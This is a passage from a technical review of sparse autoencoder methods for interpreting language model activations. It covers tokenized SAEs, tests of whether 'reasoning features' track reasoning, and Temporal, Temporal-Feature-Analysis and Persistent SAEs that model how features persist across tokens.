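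### Giving every token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the many token features to two causes. One is that the current token strongly influences the activation, even in late layers. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens of a text were usually enough to closely approximate the activation. They also compared activations from full prompts with those that each token in the vocabulary produces alone. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one, even for a Gemma model whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

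The other cause is that some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. An SAE lowers its average loss by reconstructing the common ones well, and the researchers found that reconstruction error was lower for more common tokens.

Their remedy is a table with one learned vector for each token $t$, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t).$$

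Each vector starts as the token's activation without any context. The table supplies this part of the reconstruction without using any active features, which leaves the dictionary to represent what the context changes. In the earlier "brand" example, a limit of two active features removed the pet feature. If the table supplies the token's part, the question and pet features both fit within the limit, and the error stays at 0.16 instead of rising to 4.16.

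In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across several layers, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster. The table also helped in Pythia-1.4B, a larger model. Inserting an ordinary SAE's reconstruction in layer 12 raised that model's prediction loss by 7.6%, while inserting a tokenized SAE's raised it by 4.5%. In layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. These SAEs had relatively little training, so the gap might narrow with more training.

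Some of the improvement in reconstruction is expected, because tokenized SAEs add roughly 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 features. The change in the features is more informative. Fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized SAEs responded strongly to any token on its own. In a blind rating of 20 features from each SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for the TopK design rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The researchers call these ratings preliminary because the samples are small.

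More complex features can respond to short phrases rather than topics. Dooms and Wilhelm described the first 25 features of a tokenized SAE, and only one responded to a theme throughout the text, the plots of films. Many of the others depended on two or three neighbouring tokens, such as a number followed by "feet" or "degrees". Removing single tokens from the dictionary seems to have made room mostly for short phrases.

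### Do features for reasoning respond to reasoning?

A feature can also look abstract because of how researchers chose it. Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem. Such text also contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so the comparison would also pick out a feature for one of these words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features chosen this way respond to anything more than wording.

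Their main experiments cover two Gemma 3 models from Google and a version of Llama that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They compared each of two collections of reasoning text, one on difficult mathematics problems and one on general questions, with web text. All passages were 64 tokens long.

**Ranking.** For each passage, the researchers took a feature's highest activation. They then calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average for reasoning text and the average for web text, divided by the pooled standard deviation:

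$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{web}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

They kept the 100 features with the largest $d$ for each of 14 combinations of model, layer and collection. The average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the combinations, so the features separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

The researchers also calculated how much of each feature's activation came from the 30 tokens that activated it most strongly on average. Those tokens accounted for more than half the activation in 30% to 52% of the top-ranked features for the mathematics collection and 63% to 78% for the general questions, depending on the combination.

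Next, the researchers inserted a few of a feature's top tokens into web text unrelated to reasoning. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or inserting short phrases, and used the one with the largest effect. Between 45% and 90% of features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Between 23% and 66% rose by at least 0.8, which is conventionally a large effect. In older Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of features showed a large effect.

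Concentration and injection can give different results for the same features. In one layer of the smaller Gemma 3 model, only 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics had high concentration, but 90 responded to injection. A few tokens can be enough to activate a feature that is also active on many other tokens.

Injection also does not fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text. In the combination where the fewest features responded, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but it raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

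**Rewriting.** The researchers then examined up to 20 features per combination that had not responded to injection, 248 in total. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, proposed a pattern that each feature might detect and wrote two kinds of text to test it:

- Text without reasoning that contained the pattern. This counted against the feature if its activation exceeded half of its maximum on reasoning text.
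- Paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the meaning but avoided the pattern. These counted against the feature if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini could run up to ten rounds, with five texts of each kind per round, before judging each feature on all the results. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of 117 features from three other models. One feature that had seemed to track step-by-step problem solving was also active on instructions for packing china, with plates wrapped "separately" and cups "individually".

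These tests make it hard to accept a reasoning label from a feature's ranking alone, but they are less conclusive about whether the features are purely superficial. Deciding in what order to pack china is arguably simple reasoning, though the researchers don't count it as reasoning. The paraphrase test is also demanding, since Tian and colleagues found that even features with good descriptions can be inactive on texts very similar to their examples. Running the same tests on features with a well-established meaning, such as one for a language, would show how often they reject a good feature.

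The injection test also means something different for topic features. A pet feature should activate when someone inserts "dog" and "canine" into another text, because those words suggest the topic. The word "wait" is much weaker evidence that a text contains reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the features while a model answered questions, but the results are weak evidence of what the features mean. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably disrupted the model more generally.

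### "2 + 2" and "two plus two"

A small exploratory test from 2026 varied the wording of texts while keeping their meaning. Its author gave GPT-2 Small 241 short texts from seven categories, most of them in three forms, such as "2 + 2", "two plus two" and "the sum of two and two". For each category and form, the author found the five features that most clearly distinguished those texts from texts in other categories.

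These features mostly changed with the form. The average overlap was 0.13, where overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists of five that share one feature have an overlap of 0.11. But the full set of 24,576 activations was more similar between forms of the same topic (cosine similarity 0.50) than between different topics (0.14).

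This suggests that many features together can represent a subject even when the most distinctive ones respond to its wording. The test is too rough to establish that, because some pairs differ only by a few emojis and their similarity may come from the words they share. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses a cleaner test, based on Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Converting a text from one script to the other changes all the spelling without changing the meaning.

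### Three explanations

Token features could be common because the model represents little else, because researchers select features badly, or because SAE training rewards token detail.

The evidence for shallow representations is that activations stay close to those of the last token alone, but such activations can still carry context. In the "brand" example, the activation has a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the token's direction, yet it also contains the question and the topic. Entropy rises with depth in trained models but not in random ones, which is direct evidence against shallow representations. Tokenized SAEs also found more complex features in the same layer of the same model, so the activations must already have contained that information.

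Poor selection explains much of the trouble with reasoning features. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 features ranked in the top 100 for both mathematics and general questions, although a general reasoning feature should rank highly for both. Ranking by two other measures of how well a feature separates the texts made little difference, but both also used the highest activation in each passage, so a feature for one telltale word would still score well. Selection cannot explain the results of Dooms and Wilhelm, however, because they surveyed an entire dictionary. The tests by Ma and colleagues also do not show whether better reasoning features rank below the top 100.

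Across whole dictionaries, the training objective is the best-supported explanation for token features. Adding the lookup table to the SAE eliminated most of them, even though the language model was unchanged. The "brand" example shows why an SAE without the table would favour them. If feature directions are at right angles, including a feature lowers the squared error by the square of its activation, which is 36 for the token feature and 4 for the topic feature. The topic feature would have to be active on nine times as many tokens to reduce the total error as much.

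Korznikov and colleagues tested how a feature's frequency affects whether SAEs recover it, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were far more common than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered few features beyond the most common ones. Three of the designs found 7% to 9% of all the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them but the other three found almost none, so frequency was not the only obstacle.

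Ma and colleagues derive another way in which sparsity can favour wording. Suppose that reasoning text always adds the same cue to an activation, with strength 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a typical total strength of 1, but it is spread over 100 other directions and varies from passage to passage. Under an L1 penalty, the best activation for direction $i$ is

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\big(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\ 0\big),$$

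where $x_i$ is the true strength. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8. The other strengths are typically around 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so the SAE keeps only about 1% of their combined squared strength.

This calculation assumes that the wording has a stable direction and the reasoning does not. If all reasoning text shared a direction, the SAE could keep it as easily as the cue. The argument may therefore apply to reasoning, which takes many forms, but it gives no reason to expect an SAE to miss a topic whose direction stays the same throughout a text.

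A topic is at a disadvantage mainly because it contributes little to each token. The lookup table only partly corrects this. It removes competition from the current token, but the loss still treats every position separately.

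## Training some features to change slowly across a text

A training loss can account for a topic that lasts for many tokens if it compares tokens with each other. Two methods from November 2025 do this. Temporal SAEs train a fifth of the dictionary to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new. Luo and colleagues trace the general idea to slow feature analysis, which predates today's language models. In a video, for example, most pixels change from frame to frame while the object on screen stays the same, so whatever changes slowly is a good guide to what the video shows.

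### The losses of a Temporal SAE

Bhalla and colleagues begin with a simple model of how people produce language. Each token depends on the earlier tokens, on high-level variables such as subject and intent, and on low-level ones such as a word's grammatical gender. They make two assumptions about how a language model represents these variables:

- The high-level variables stay nearly the same from one token to the next, while the low-level ones can change at every token.
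- The high-level variables are enough to reconstruct an activation roughly, and the low-level ones supply the rest.

The first assumption has a precedent in the topic-and-syntax model of Griffiths and colleagues, where a document's mixture of topics stays fixed while word classes change from word to word.

The SAE has about 16,000 features, with an average of 20 active per token. Bhalla and colleagues designate the first 20% as high-level and the other 80% as low-level. Let $f_H$ be the activations of the high-level features and $W_H$ their directions, while $f$ and $W$ cover the whole dictionary. Training uses two reconstruction terms:

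$$\mathcal{L}_H = \lVert x_t - W_H f_H(x_t) - b \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \lVert x_t - W f(x_t) - b \rVert_2^2.$$

The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and the low-level features reduce the error that remains. A Matryoshka SAE with two nested dictionaries has the same two loss terms. The new term is a contrastive loss that compares the high-level activations of neighbouring tokens.

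A batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the training text. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations at the later token of pair $i$ and the earlier token of pair $j$. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log \frac{e^{S_{jj}}}{\sum_i e^{S_{ij}}}.$$

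The contrastive loss is low when each token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles the neighbours of other tokens. The full loss adds this term to the reconstruction terms with a weight of 1. Training uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, but the finished SAE still reads one token position at a time.

### One batch of three pairs

Suppose a batch has three pairs: "Which brand" from the earlier text about a dog, "prime number" from a proof, and "melted butter" from a recipe. Training then goes through these steps:

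1. The SAE encodes all six tokens, and the two reconstruction terms measure the error at the later token of each pair.
2. The contrastive loss takes the high-level activations and compares every later token with every earlier one.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the SAE to lower the total.

With invented values, the similarities might be:

| | "Which" | "prime" | "melted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brand" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
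| "number" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "butter" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For "brand", the fraction inside the logarithm is $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9} + 2e^{0.1}) = 0.53$, which contributes a loss of 0.64. The other rows and columns give the same value, so the contrastive loss is 1.28.

If the high-level group held only token features, no two of these tokens would share one, and every similarity would be 0. Each fraction would then be 1/3 and the loss 2.20. If the high-level features had the same activations on every token of every text, every similarity would be 1, and the loss would again be 2.20. The loss therefore discourages features that never change as well as features that change at every token.

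The contrast rewards subject matter only indirectly. Features for a subject help tell pairs in a batch apart because most come from texts on different subjects, but features for an author's style or a document's layout would help too. If the batch also included a pair from another text about dogs, the loss would favour making the two dog texts look different.

### Probes for subject, source passage and part of speech

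To find out what the features represent, Bhalla and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. They encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and trained probes to predict each token's part of speech, the question it came from, and the subject of that question. Some probes used only 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, and others used all of them.

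Temporal SAEs predicted the subject and the source question much better than Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs, and were little or no worse at predicting part of speech. The results held on Wikipedia and web text, and in both Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. This is good evidence that the contrastive loss makes contextual information easier to find in a few features.

The evidence that the method separates meaning from grammar is weaker. The high-level features predicted subject and source question better than the low-level features did, but both groups predicted part of speech equally well. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction terms, which require the high-level features to reconstruct the whole activation, including a good deal of information about the current token. *Beyond Token Scale* makes a related objection that Temporal SAEs still have to reproduce single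 tokens, so training still encourages them to represent surface detail.

The researchers then varied the method on Pythia-160M. The table shows how each change affected the accuracy of probes with five features.

| Change | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a random token fewer than 25 positions back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the dictionary is high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
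| A tenth of the dictionary is high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalty on the squared difference between neighbours, without the contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last row supports the contrastive design. Simply penalizing differences between neighbours gave worse results on subject and source question, and even left the high-level group less smooth.

In the first row, contrasting each token with a more distant one made it easier to identify the source question but harder to identify part of speech. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a feature stays active for a fixed number of consecutive tokens. The table gives the chance that such a feature, when active on one token, is also active on the comparison token.

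| Length of the active stretch | Previous token | Random token 1 to 24 positions back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 90% | 19% |
| 500 tokens | 99.8% | 97.5% |

When training compares adjacent tokens, a feature for a ten-word question looks almost as stable as a topic feature. Comparing tokens farther apart distinguishes the two, so the high-level group should contain fewer local context features and grammatical patterns that span a few words.

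With the longer distance, accuracy on the source question rose, but accuracy on the subject fell slightly. If slower features were generally more semantic, both should have risen. The result fits the idea that the contrast mainly favours features that identify a particular passage. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences, so a change of 0.02 may be due to chance.

### Are the high-level features smoother?

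To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues take every feature that is active somewhere in a text and find its largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to how much the model's own activation changed:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_t \frac{|f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_{t-1})|}{\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert_2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of features active in the text, and lower values mean smoother features. For Gemma 2 2B, averages over many texts were:

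| SAE | All features | First 20% | Other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – |

The dictionary as a whole is no smoother than a BatchTopK dictionary. The contrastive loss seems to have sorted slow features into one group and fast features into the other. Nesting alone does not explain this, because the Matryoshka SAE's first group was less smooth than its second on the same measure.

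This measure also depends on activation size, so a feature whose activations were exactly half the size of another's would score as twice as smooth. The Temporal SAE's high-level group is also the smoothest on three other measures in the paper, but the size of its lead varies. On a measure based on wavelets, it scored 3.85 and the Matryoshka SAE's first group scored 7.94. On a ratio of high to low frequencies, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.77. The Matryoshka SAE's first group was smoother than its second on both of these measures, so nesting may account for part of the separation. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues report 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group, but Luo and colleagues found the opposite order when they later trained their own version.

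Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about algebra into one text, then plotted the eight most active features. In the SAE trained to have slowly changing features, different features became active in different passages, with fairly clear transitions. Some stayed active after their passage had ended, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model retains earlier context. In the biology question, activations rose and fell with each answer option. The strongest features of the other SAEs were noisier or stayed active across all four passages. These plots illustrate what the method can do, but only on a few chosen texts.

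Training for smoothness made performance only slightly worse on standard measures. In Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for the other two SAEs, and all three had an average autointerpretation score of 0.83. Absorption was slightly higher than in the Matryoshka SAE (0.24 against 0.22), but this difference is small given how much the rate varies. Training needs more memory because each batch must include the neighbouring tokens.

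### Steering and human preference data

Steering means changing a feature's activation while the model generates text, to influence what the text is about. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with about 30 features at strengths from 10 to 15,000. A larger language model gave each output two grades from 0 to 3, one for containing the feature's concept and one for coherence.

Temporal SAEs gave the best trade-off between the two grades, ahead of both the team's own Matryoshka SAE and the best public SAE for the model. At high strength, steering with a Temporal SAE feature for medical case reports still produced a readable report about a 42-year-old smoker, while steering with the corresponding Matryoshka feature produced a long string of repeated digits. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that slow features suit steering because steering raises a feature on every token, which is close to how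 slow features normally behave.

The comparison with the public SAE is less fair, because the matched features often represented different things. A Temporal SAE feature for "words related to Colorado or colon" was paired with one for references to Ohio, and each output had to match its own feature's description. The team's Matryoshka SAE is a better baseline because it has the same size and training data. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow features, because about a quarter of the steered features are in the low-level group, judging by their numbers (the paper numbers high-level features first).

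Bhalla and colleagues also used the features to study a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses from an AI assistant. Anthropic had collected the dataset to train models to be helpful and harmless. For the first 1,000 examples, the researchers averaged each feature's activation over each response and looked for features that were more active in rejected responses than in chosen ones.

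Some of these features were expected, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others seemed irrelevant, such as "legal and formal language" and "quotes and speech". Response length may explain them. In the examples, people often had to choose between a long response that complied with a harmful request and a short, unhelpful one, and they preferred the short one. Rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. The seemingly irrelevant features correlated more strongly with this difference in length than the safety-related ones did.

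This finding is useful to anyone training a model on the data, since the model could learn to prefer short answers. Comparing the lengths directly would also have revealed the pattern, but the features gave the researchers a reason to check. The Matryoshka SAE instead highlighted topics such as bicycle components, which had no obvious connection to the data. The Temporal SAE's list was not purely semantic. The feature with the largest difference had the vague description "varied text concepts", and the top 15 included one for "the word the".

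### Separating what earlier tokens predict

Temporal Feature Analysis uses the earlier tokens directly, both during and after training. The method comes from *Priors in Time*, which showed that a standard SAE assumes tokens are independent of each other. The conference version also calls the method a "Temporal SAE", but it has little in common with Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE.

The argument about independence is short. An SAE's sparsity penalty is a sum over positions. If we interpret the loss as the negative logarithm of a probability, the penalty corresponds to the prior

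$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big),$$

where $z_t$ is the list of feature activations at token $t$ and $R$ is the penalty. A probability that splits into a product like this describes independent events. Since every factor has the same form, the prior also expects about the same number of active features at the start of a text as at the end.

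Neither assumption matches the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily through a text. Combinations of the previous 500 activations explained up to 80% of the variance in the current one, while 500 random directions would explain about 22% in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's.

The method therefore writes each activation as the sum of a predictable part and a new part, $x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$, where both parts use the same dictionary $D$. At a token such as "brand", it works as follows:

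1. An encoder turns the current activation and all earlier ones into codes, which are lists of feature activations.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens. This gives the predictable code $z_{p,t}$.
3. The method subtracts $D z_{p,t}$ from the activation.
4. A standard TopK or BatchTopK encoder represents what is left with a few active features, which form the new code $z_{n,t}$.

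The training loss is

$$\lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t}),$$

so only the new code has to be sparse. Averaging explains why the predictable code should favour topics. Suppose that ten earlier tokens all have a pet feature with activation 2 and that each has its own token feature with activation 6. An equal average keeps the pet feature at 2 but reduces each token feature to 0.6.

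The name "predictable" is slightly too strong, because the attention layer uses the current activation to decide which earlier tokens to draw on. If "brand" had occurred before, the layer could attend to the earlier copy, and the predictable part could then include some information about the current token itself.

On stories, web text and code, the full method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. The predictable part supplied 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance on its own, compared with 64% to 66% for the new part. Much of the predictable part may therefore be an average that differs little between texts, and it carries less information about a particular context than its length suggests.

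*Priors in Time* also split the activations over each text into slow and fast components with equal energy. The table shows how similar each code was to each component, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

An average over earlier tokens naturally changes slowly, so the predictable code's result mostly confirms that the method works as designed. The row for standard SAEs is more informative because it supports the view that they represent fast changes better than slow ones.

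### Event boundaries and garden-path sentences

To test whether the slow part follows anything meaningful, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with clear boundaries between events, then compared the codes of every pair of tokens in a story. Predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while standard SAE codes and the new code showed little similarity within or across events. In another story, the predictable codes grouped tokens by event, while standard SAE codes grouped them by wording, putting the repeated "and"s together.

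These results show that the predictable code follows the progress of a story, but they show less clearly that it follows events. Tokens from the same event are usually closer together, and any running average is more similar at nearby tokens. Some boundaries are also easy to detect. In one story, two girls look at the stars and then one types a Python program, so the text also changes from prose to code. A stronger test would compare tokens the same distance apart, with and without a boundary between them, in stories that keep the same style throughout.

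To test grammar, the researchers used GPT-5 to generate 50 garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first reading. In "The old man the boat", for example, most readers first take "the old man" as a phrase, then have to revise that reading because "man" is the verb and "the old" is its subject. The researchers also made an unambiguous version of each sentence, such as "The sailors man the boat", and then measured the similarity between the codes for the subject, the verb and the object.

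These similarities were nearly the same in both versions for the predictable code but changed a great deal for the other codes. When the researchers clustered the words by their predictable codes, the groups also matched the correct reading. They conclude that the method parses garden-path sentences correctly and that standard SAEs follow the misleading cue.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model processes text from left to right, so at "man" it has not yet processed "the boat", which is needed to determine the correct reading. The researchers acknowledge this and expect the code to leave both readings possible. But a code that averages over earlier words might also give similar results for both versions, whether or not it represents grammar. Showing that the code represents "man" as a verb would require a probe for part of speech or an intervention that changes how the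 model continues the sentence.

One experiment tested whether changing a word's code would change the model's predictions. The researchers assigned nine familiar words to the points of a small graph and gave the model a long list of words produced by moving at random between connected points. The model learned from the list which words could follow each other. The predictable code reproduced the shape of the graph. Replacing one word's predictable code with another's changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words, while the same replacement with the other codes worked for none. This is limited but direct evidence that the predictable code contains information the model uses.

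Temporal Feature Analysis also has practical limits. Training on Llama was sometimes unstable until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a late layer, the new code accounted for most of the reconstruction, perhaps because the model discards context that is no longer useful for its next prediction. Ordinary feature dashboards work for the new code, but the predictable code can have many features active at once, so it can show that a passage has a stable context without providing a short list of features that identify that context.

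### Slow does not always mean semantic

Both methods depend on an assumption about what changes slowly, but they apply it differently. Bhalla and colleagues expect slow features to represent meaning and fast ones to represent syntax. *Priors in Time* reports that its slow code represents the structure of garden-path sentences, which is syntactic. Grammatical information can last for many tokens. For example, a plural feature in Pythia-70M stays active throughout a relative clause.

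The features also don't split cleanly into topic and local detail. Judging by their index numbers, the Temporal SAE's low-level group includes features for vaccines, psychological concepts and the spread of cancer. Its high-level group includes a feature for "Colorado or colon", which probably responds to the letters the two words share. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the new code has readable features for optimism and manipulation. The predictable code clearly separated the user's text from the assistant's in a conversation, a difference that lasts for many tokens but doesn't indicate the subject.

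The distinction matters when researchers use slow features to support claims about abstract processes such as reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a Temporal SAE to follow a model as it learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn a reward. It used this type of SAE because reasoning unfolds over a sequence of tokens. Easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct answers and basic calculation, while problems of medium difficulty also strengthened features for multi-step reasoning. But the layout and vocabulary of a worked solution also persist from step to step, and tests by Ma and colleagues show how easily a feature for wording can be mistaken for one about reasoning.

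Luo and colleagues object more generally that both methods can let researchers' expectations bias what the SAE learns, because researchers decide in advance which features should carry information over time. The objection applies most clearly to Temporal SAEs. Training determines what each high-level feature represents, but the researcher chooses how many features are high-level and how far apart the tokens in a pair are. In the experiments on Pythia-160M, both choices affected the results. Making half of the dictionary high-level instead of a fifth changed the accuracy for source question and part of speech almost as much as using more distant tokens did.

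Temporal Feature Analysis lets both codes use any dictionary entry instead of assigning entries to groups, but it still allows only two kinds of information. Neither method has a separate place for a feature that lasts for one question or clause. Bhalla and colleagues suggest adding more levels for books, paragraphs, sentences and tokens, but each added level would need more memory and computation, and researchers would still have to choose the levels in advance.

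## Learning how long each feature lasts

In July 2026, Luo and colleagues introduced an SAE that learns a timescale for each feature, so researchers do not have to choose the levels in advance. They first showed that features of ordinary SAEs already differ in how long they persist, although nothing in the training loss encourages them to. *Priors in Time* had found a similar dependence on earlier tokens in a model's activations as a whole.

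### Persistence in ordinary SAEs

Let $p_j(t)$ be the projection of the model's activation at token $t$ onto the direction of feature $j$, that is, how far the activation extends in that direction. The persistence measure takes the tokens where the feature is active and looks at the projection $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t+\tau) \mid f_j(t) > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t) \mid f_j(t) > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}.$$

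Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over tokens. Suppose the projection onto a pet direction averages 1 over all text, 5 where the pet feature is active, and 2 at a distance of 16 tokens. Then $R(16) = (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the rise is still there. The median features in two SAEs for Pythia-160M had these values:

| Distance in tokens | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
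| 64 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In Gemma 2 2B, the medians at 512 tokens were 0.04 and 0.03. Individual features varied widely, and some that persisted for a few tokens had faded by 32 tokens.

As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents so that no two adjacent sentences came from the same one. This keeps each sentence's grammar but removes the connections between sentences. In the shuffled text, persistence fell to about zero at long distances. Persistence decays with distance $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-\beta}$, with $\beta \approx 0.32$ for natural documents and about 0.9 for shuffled ones. Increasing the distance eightfold therefore halves persistence in a natural document but cuts it to about 15% in a shuffled one.

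The control is good evidence that something lasts beyond the sentence, but it may not be the topic, since a document's author, format and language also stay the same. Because $R$ uses the model's activation, it can also be high where the feature itself is no longer active but others with similar directions have become active.

A second experiment tested whether an SAE's activations on earlier tokens improve its reconstruction at the current token. Luo and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and added its activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier to its reconstruction, with one learned weight per feature. At a distance of one token, this reduced the BatchTopK SAE's error by 0.89% on Pythia-160M and about 0.40% on Gemma 2 2B. At 32 tokens, the reduction was 0.22% on Pythia, and there was none on Gemma. Activations from shuffled text gave no improvement at any distance.

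These gains are small, and those at one token could come from common two-word phrases. The weights are more informative. Between 76% and 91% of them were positive, depending on the model and the SAE, so for most features, past activity predicts that the SAE's current reconstruction has too little of the same direction. In a later test, the researchers let each past feature add the directions of eight others. Features with the most similar directions helped more than features that tend to be active nearby. Feature splitting may explain part of this, because a split feature's nearest neighbours often represent almost the same thing.

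### Carrying activations forward

A Persistent SAE builds this carrying forward into the reconstruction. At each token, an ordinary BatchTopK encoder produces new activations $a_j(t)$, about 20 of them nonzero. The SAE then mixes them with what remains from earlier tokens:

$$h_j(t) = (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t) + \lambda_j\, h_j(t-1).$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the state $h(t)$ instead of from $a(t)$. Each feature has its own persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 0.999, which training adjusts along with the other weights, so nobody chooses in advance which features are slow. With $\lambda_j = 0$ a feature has no memory, as in a standard SAE.

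If a feature receives no new activation, its state shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ at every token. Its half-life is the $n$ for which $\lambda^n = \tfrac12$, or $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$. The table also shows how the state decays after a single activation of 10.

| $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens | State at that token | State ten tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
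| 0.999 | 693 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

A single activation hardly changes a slow feature's state. The state grows only if activations keep coming, so it measures how frequent they have been recently, much as the simplified attention head for the pet feature measures the proportion of pet words.

Slow features help because the limit of 20 applies to new activations, not to the state. Suppose a topic has strength 2 on every token. A standard SAE must use one of its places for the topic on every token, but a Persistent SAE with $\lambda = 0.9$ can use a fifth as many by activating the feature at strength 10 on every fifth token. The state then moves between about 1.6 and 2.4, and the average squared error is about 0.09, compared with 4 if the SAE left the topic out.

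The state has far more nonzero entries than the new activations, about 475 per token on Pythia-160M and 560 on Gemma 2 2B, but most are small remnants of earlier activations. With the decoder limited to the 40 largest entries, the Persistent SAE explained 93% of the variance on Pythia and 72% on Gemma, compared with 93% and 73% for BatchTopK. With only 20, it explained slightly less than BatchTopK on both models. The Persistent SAE adds only one number per feature, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis needs an attention layer with about a billion parameters.

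### Many fast features and a few slow ones

Most of the learned coefficients are small. On Pythia-160M the median is about 0.13, and 95% of features are below 0.44, which means they carry less than half of their state to the next token. Among the slow features that Luo and colleagues present as examples, the highest coefficient is 0.70 for Pythia and 0.92 for Gemma, which correspond to half-lives of about two and eight tokens. The design allows half-lives of hundreds of tokens, but they seem to be rare.

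The few slow features still contribute a lot to the state. On Pythia, about half of the state's total size at any token comes from the previous token. The average coefficient, weighted by each feature's contribution, must therefore be about 0.5, which is higher than the coefficients of 95% of the features.

Starting the coefficients at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 led to nearly the same distribution after training, with medians between 0.13 and 0.14. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15. Giving each feature its own coefficient made more difference. When all features shared one coefficient, training set it to about 0.04, which leaves almost no memory. With 100 coefficients, each shared by a fixed group of features, 95% of features were below 0.18, so sharing hides most of the slow features.

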